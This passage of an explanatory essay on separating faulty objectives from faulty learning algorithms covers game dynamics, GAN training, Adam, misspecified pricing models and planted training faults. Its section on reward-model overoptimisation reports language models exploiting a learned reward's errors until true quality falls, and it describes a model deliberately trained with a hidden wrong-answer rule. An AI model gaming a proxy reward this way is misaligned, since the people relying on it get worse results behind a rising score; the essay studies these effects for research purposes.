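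The reply is less convincing if the standard is supposed to guide the learners. Telling three firms to reach an equilibrium is poor advice if they can't find one from what they know. A critic may also be able to show that an unreachable equilibrium is bad for another reason. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) illustrates this with two small games. In one, the players could all do better than at the equilibrium, and learners move away from it. That equilibrium would be a doubtful goal even if learners could reach it. In the other, no outcome is better for everyone than the equilibrium, and learners who start nearby stay nearby.

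Biggar and colleagues propose changing the target. They would define the meaning of a game by where a standard learning rule takes the players, continuing a proposal that Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) made in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*. This makes convergence much easier, because players who end up in a cycle now count as having converged. The definition helps with predicting behaviour but not with deciding how to play rock-paper-scissors, since players who follow the rule keep moving around the even mixture of the three moves and never settle on it.

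A more useful target for players is a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal recommends a move to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. With traffic lights, for example, you are better off stopping if the other driver has a green light. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can reach this kind of equilibrium. They suggest, not entirely seriously, a conservation law under which coordination has to come either from the target or from the way players learn.

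No-regret learners are a still larger class, with a weaker guarantee. A learner has no regret if, in the long run, it does at least as well on average as it would have by always making any one move. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) notes that when every player learns this way, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and always make the same move. Their play from round to round may still cycle or become chaotic.

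This target can be too easy to reach. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors follow a shared signal that picks the same move for both, at random, each time. They always tie, and a player who decided in advance to play only paper would also break even on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player whose signal is rock knows that her opponent will play rock too, and could win by playing paper.

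## Telling a bad objective from a bad algorithm

A learner that never settles may still have a good objective. The learner that minimised x² used gradient descent, which repeatedly subtracts a multiple of the slope from x. It failed only when that multiple, called the step size, was too large, so the objective was not at fault.

Convergence can even depend on the objective's units. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on x² converges to zero. The slope of 10x² is ten times steeper, so each step turns x into −x and gradient descent alternates between the two values forever. Yet 10x² ranks every pair of options as x² does, so neither can be the better objective. In general, gradient descent on cx² converges only if the step size is less than 1/c.

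### When smaller steps don't help

Suppose one player chooses x to make xy as small as possible, while another chooses y to make it as large as possible. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither can gain by moving alone. If both take gradient steps simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, x becomes x − 0.1y and y becomes y + 0.1x. From (1, 1) they move to (0.9, 1.1), and their squared distance from the solution rises from 2 to 2.02. They move about 0.5% further away at every step, so after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far away as at the start.

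As Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, prove for a family of games that includes this one, simultaneous steps lead away from the solution whatever the step size. A step size of 0.01 only slows the players' escape to 0.005% a step. Someone who tried nothing but smaller steps might therefore conclude that the game was at fault. But some other rules reach the solution with a step size of 0.1:

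| Update rule | Effect on the distance from the solution |
|---|---|
| Both players step at once | Grows by 0.5% a step |
| Players take turns | Goes up and down forever |
| Extragradient | Shrinks by 0.5% a step |
| Consensus optimisation | Shrinks by 9.4% a step |

In the extragradient method, the players find the slopes at the point an ordinary step would reach, then use those slopes to step from their current position. In consensus optimisation, both players also try to make the slopes smaller, and here that goal has a weight of 1.

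### Adam on a simple problem

Adam, one of the most widely used methods for training neural networks, adjusts its steps by dividing each slope by the square root of a running average of the squared slopes. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi and colleagues (2018) found simple problems on which Adam converges to the worst possible answer.

Suppose x must lie between −1 and 1, and the learner sees three losses in rotation: 3x, −x and −x. Their average is x/3, so the best answer is −1. Gradient descent gets there, because each round takes it down by three units and up by two. Adam's result depends on a setting called β₂, the weight that the running average gives to the past. With Adam's other main setting, momentum, switched off, the steps in each round settle down to these multiples of the step size:

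| Slope | Step if β₂ = 0.1 | Step if β₂ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.05 down | 1.51 down |
| −1 | 0.76 up | 0.52 up |
| −1 | 0.97 up | 0.54 up |
| Whole round | 0.68 up | 0.44 down |

When β₂ is 0.1, the average changes so quickly that Adam divides the steep slope by 2.9 and the gentle ones by only 1.3 and 1.0. The two small steps up then add up to more than the large step down, and x goes to 1, the worst answer. When β₂ is 0.9, Adam divides all three slopes by roughly the same amount, and x goes to −1.

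Reddi and colleagues prove that for any fixed settings in the usual range, there is a problem on which Adam fails to converge. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) points out that the problem in their proof changes with the settings. An engineer instead has a fixed problem and can choose the settings. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) recommends choosing them to suit the problem, and in particular the number of batches the data are divided into. Reddi and colleagues had also written that the settings need to depend on the problem, as *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) notes, so both sides agree on a remedy that doesn't change the objective.

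Adam also fails to converge if its step size never shrinks towards zero. *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (2024) proves this even for minimising the average squared distance to random data points, where the best answer is their mean. Each new batch of data keeps moving the estimate. This failure is no reason to reject the objective, since the mean is a sensible thing to estimate.

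### A wrong model of the world

A learner can also fail because none of the possibilities it considers is true. Suppose a shop wants to maximise revenue and believes that each extra £1 on the price loses one sale a day. It has two theories of daily sales at a price of p pounds: 12 − p, which makes £6 the best price, and 8 − p, which makes £4 the best price. Each morning the shop picks a theory at random, in proportion to how probable it thinks each one is, and charges that theory's best price. This method is called Thompson sampling. In fact, each extra £1 loses two sales, and average sales are 15 − 2p:

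| Price | High theory predicts | Low theory predicts | Actual average sales | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | £18 |
| £4 | 8 | 4 | 7 | £28 |

At £6, sales are closer to the low theory's prediction, so the shop becomes more inclined to charge £4. At £4, they are closer to the high theory's prediction, so it becomes more inclined to charge £6. Its beliefs never settle, however much data it collects. If sales vary equally at both prices, it charges each price half the time and averages £23 a day, although it could make £28 by always charging £4. Revenue is a sensible objective for the shop, and changing it would not help. If the shop instead corrected its estimate to two lost sales for each £1 increase in price, its theories would become 12 − 2p and 8 − 2p. All the evidence would then favour the first, and the shop would settle on £3 and make £27.

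The example follows a pricing problem in Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*. The average evidence for the high theory at price p is

(H − L) × (a − (H + L)/2 + (b′ − b)p).

H and L are the sales at a price of zero under the two theories, and a is the true figure. Each extra £1 loses b sales, but the shop believes it loses b′. With the numbers above, the evidence is 4 × (15 − 10 − 6) = −4 at £6 and +4 at £4.

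Dai and colleagues show that two theories with different best prices lead to one of three outcomes, leaving aside exact ties. If each theory's best price produces evidence against that theory, the shop's beliefs never settle. If one theory fits better at both prices, the shop settles on it. If each theory's best price produces evidence for that theory, the shop settles on one of the two, depending on early luck. This last case arises if true sales are 7.5 − 0.5p, and the shop may then charge £4 forever and make £22 a day, when £6 would bring in £27.

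Changing the algorithm can hide a wrong model without correcting it. Suppose sales are 15 − 2p again, but the shop considers every theory of the form A − p and always charges the best price according to its current estimate of A. It now settles on £5 with an estimate of 10. The shop makes £25, still less than it would at £4, but predicted and actual sales are both 5, so it sees no sign that anything is wrong.

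The way a learner updates its beliefs matters too. Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time, but the learner considers only two possibilities, 30% and 70%. Under Bayes' rule, the learner becomes ever more certain of 70%, the closer of the two. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) studies a more cautious learner, who moves only a fraction of the way towards each Bayesian update. If the fraction shrinks at a suitable rate, such as 1/n at the nth toss, the learner's forecast converges to the best mixture of the possibilities. In this example, the mixture puts 62.5% probability on the 70% coin, which gives the correct forecast of 55%.

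If the learner instead moves the same small fraction of the way each time, its beliefs never settle, but they stay near the right mixture most of the time, so it forecasts better than the Bayesian whose beliefs converge. When people respond to each other's choices, those with a wrong model can also do better than those with the right one, as He and Libgober (2020) find for some games in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*.

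### The dispute over adversarial networks

Researchers could test competing explanations for a failure in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network, the generator, makes fake images, and another, the discriminator, classifies images as real or fake. The generator is trained to increase the discriminator's errors, and the discriminator is trained to reduce them. At the intended solution, the fakes have the same distribution as the real images, but in practice training was often unstable.

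Martin Arjovsky and colleagues blamed the objective. With a perfect discriminator, the original generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between the real and generated data. If all the real data are at 0 and all the fakes are at θ, the divergence is log 2 for every θ except 0, so moving the fakes from 10 to 1 doesn't reduce it. In 2017 Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with the Wasserstein distance, which in this example is the absolute value of θ and falls steadily as the fakes approach the data.

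Mescheder and colleagues used the same example to argue that the training dynamics caused the trouble. Their discriminator has a single parameter, ψ, which is the slope of its score. Near the solution, the Wasserstein version is then the game xy, with θ and ψ in place of x and y. While the fakes are away from 0, the slope gets steeper and pushes them towards the data. The slope is steepest when they arrive, so it pushes them past the data. The new objective prevents this only if engineers train the discriminator to completion before each generator step, which they rarely have time to do.

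Mescheder and colleagues compared nine methods. Five converge when started near the solution, even if the data occupy only a thin part of the space, as photographs probably do in the space of all possible pixel arrangements. The original method and the Wasserstein version are not among them. If the data are spread more smoothly, the original method converges from nearby, but the Wasserstein version still may not.

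One remedy is to penalise the discriminator for a steep slope at the real data. With a penalty weight of 1 and simultaneous steps of 0.1, the players in the one-number example spiral inwards, getting about 4.6% closer to the solution per step on average. The penalty technically changes the discriminator's objective, but it is more like a change of update rule than a change of goal. The discriminator is flat at the solution, so the penalty is zero there and the solution stays the same.

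So Arjovsky and colleagues had found a real fault in the objective, but replacing it was not enough to make training converge. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared several versions on a large scale to test whether such changes improved results. With enough tuning and random restarts, most of them reached similar scores. None consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper that gives the generator a slightly different loss. This suggests that some reported improvements came from more tuning rather than better objectives, although similar scores can't show that the methods were equally easy to train.

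Image generation has since largely moved to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Their usual training objective is a prediction error with no opposing player, so this kind of cycling doesn't arise. The switch solved the practical problem for most users, but diffusion models differ from GANs in so many ways that we can't tell from their success who was right in 2017.

### Settling on the wrong answer

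People also make the opposite mistake of taking convergence as a sign that the objective is right. Suppose a learner minimises x² but every slope it receives is 1 too high. With a step size of 0.1, each step turns x into 0.8x − 0.1, and the learner settles smoothly at −0.5 instead of 0. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Stable but Wrong* that, for a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum and a suitable step size, a lasting error in the slopes makes gradient descent converge to a wrong point.

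They then planted faults in three kinds of training. In one, a simulated one-legged robot learned to hop. After a million steps of normal training, they took 1 point off the reward for every step. The robot kept learning, but its true score fell from 3,193 to between 1,862 and 2,250, a drop of 30–42%. The robot normally gets 1 point for each step it stays up, and a run ends when it falls, so the change probably removed much of its incentive to stay upright. Taking the same amount off every step would be harmless if all runs had the same length.

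In another version, Zhang and colleagues left the correct reward unchanged but made the algorithm faulty by sometimes reversing the learner's estimate of whether an action was better or worse than usual. Reversing 30% of these estimates did no consistent harm, while reversing 70% eventually reduced the robot's score by 98%. This is mostly because reversing a share p multiplies the average signal by 1 − 2p, which keeps the signal's direction at 30% but flips it at 70%. Zhang and colleagues also say that the robot experiments show only that training did not blow up, not that it converged.

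In the second kind of training, every training picture of a car had a faint square in the corner. The loss continued to fall as an image classifier trained on these pictures, but after 20 or more further passes through the data, its accuracy on ordinary pictures of cars was 28 to 32 percentage points lower. Giving about half the cars random wrong labels did less harm, and the classifier still recognised 92–94% of cars.

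In the third experiment, Zhang and colleagues taught the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply its final answer to a school mathematics problem by 1.25 whenever the problem involved percentages, ratios or fractions. The training loss fell from 0.237 to 0.007 and levelled off. Accuracy fell from 67% to about 6% on those problems, but only from 77% to about 70% on the others.

The last result was almost inevitable, since a model that learned these lessons perfectly would get nearly every such problem wrong. The experiments show that training can go wrong in this way without any sign of it in the training loss. They can't show how often this happens, because the researchers planted every fault.

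Their chest X-ray example shows a more realistic fault. In the training set, every patient with an enlarged heart had an image taken from the front, and every healthy patient had one taken from the back. A classifier reached 97.9% accuracy on held-out images with the same pattern, but only 39.6% when the pattern was reversed. The labels were correct and the loss was standard. The fault was in the choice of training examples, as it was with the agent that had always found its coin in the same place.

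### How far to optimise a learned reward

Optimising against a reward model can improve results up to a point and worsen them beyond it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured where that point lies. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model as the "gold standard" instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, optimised language models against these, and tracked the gold score.

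They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it started. The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. This gives d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, and the average gold score is close to

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score changes as follows:

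| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose this formula when they had data only up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted well when they tested it up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the best formula was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

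That two very different algorithms both failed is good evidence that the reward model is at fault. Changing the training method also did little to help. Penalising moves away from the original behaviour had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Larger reward models and more data did improve the gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

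Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall with these methods, as judged by GPT-4. The formula for reinforcement learning fits the results well, but a quadratic curve in d does too, so they support the general shape more than the exact equation.

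Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They treat the true scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the largest divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. If p is 0.01, the data limit the gain to 3.9 standard deviations with 100,000 comparisons, and to only 4.5 with a million. With 100,000 comparisons, the two terms are equal when K is 7.6, which corresponds to picking the best of about 5,400 answers. Choosing from more answers than that can't raise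 the limit and may exploit the reward model's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable gold score grew as they increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation with exact labels and 95–96% with noisy labels, the latter a little less than the range their abstract gives. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fitted about as well. They reweighted or selected sampled answers instead of training the language model further. Their gold standard was again another model, and if people's judgements differ systematically from that model's, the safe amount of optimisation could be smaller.

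### Finding out what went wrong

Four checks help to separate a bad objective from a bad algorithm:

1. Check that a best answer exists. The likelihood for a mixture of two bell curves has no maximum, for example, and a pencil-and-paper argument is enough to show it.
2. Keep the objective and change the algorithm. Try smaller steps first, then a different update rule, and give each version a similar amount of tuning.
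3. Keep the algorithm and change the objective. Retune the step size for the new one, because a difference in scale can look like a difference in quality. With a step size of 1, gradient descent alternates on x² but converges on 0.1x².
4. Score the results on a measure that nobody optimised, and do it several times during training, since a good early score may fall later.

If the learner has beliefs about the world, a further check is to keep the objective and the algorithm the same but let the learner consider a wider range of theories. The shop would have found its mistake if it had considered different slopes.

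The combination of results matters more than any one of them:

| What happens | What it supports |
|---|---|
| No best answer exists | The objective needs changing, or the options need limits |
| One algorithm fails, but another converges and does well on the outside measure | The first algorithm was at fault |
| A best answer exists, but every algorithm tried fails | No verdict yet: the answer may be hard to reach, or the model or the data may be wrong |
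| Only the new objective converges | The new objective is easier for this algorithm, which doesn't make it a better goal |
| Several algorithms converge and all do badly on the outside measure | The objective, the data or a shared model of the world is wrong |
| The outside score rises, then falls, under several algorithms | The objective is a proxy that works only up to a point |
| Two results tie on the objective but differ on the outside measure | The objective or the data leave out something that matters |

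The middle rows are easy to misread. A researcher who tried 50 step sizes on the game xy, always moving both players at once, would see 50 failures and might wrongly blame the game. Because all 50 runs use simultaneous updates, they are little better as evidence than one. An extragradient run would be far more informative.

The outside measure must also be able to reveal the suspected error. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search for the best material and studied 19 runs that ended with the learner preferring a good region to a better one it had hardly explored. Ten extra observations at random places corrected none of the runs, while five from the neglected region corrected all 19. The researchers knew where to look, which people often don't. In the X-ray example, someone could guess that the camera angle mattered and ask for images of healthy patients taken from the front, but a test on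 more images from the same source would not have revealed the error.

An outside measure stays independent only while nobody selects on it. If a team trains 1,000 versions of a model and releases the one with the best outside score, it has optimised that score. To find out how good the released version is, the team then needs a measure it didn't use in the selection.
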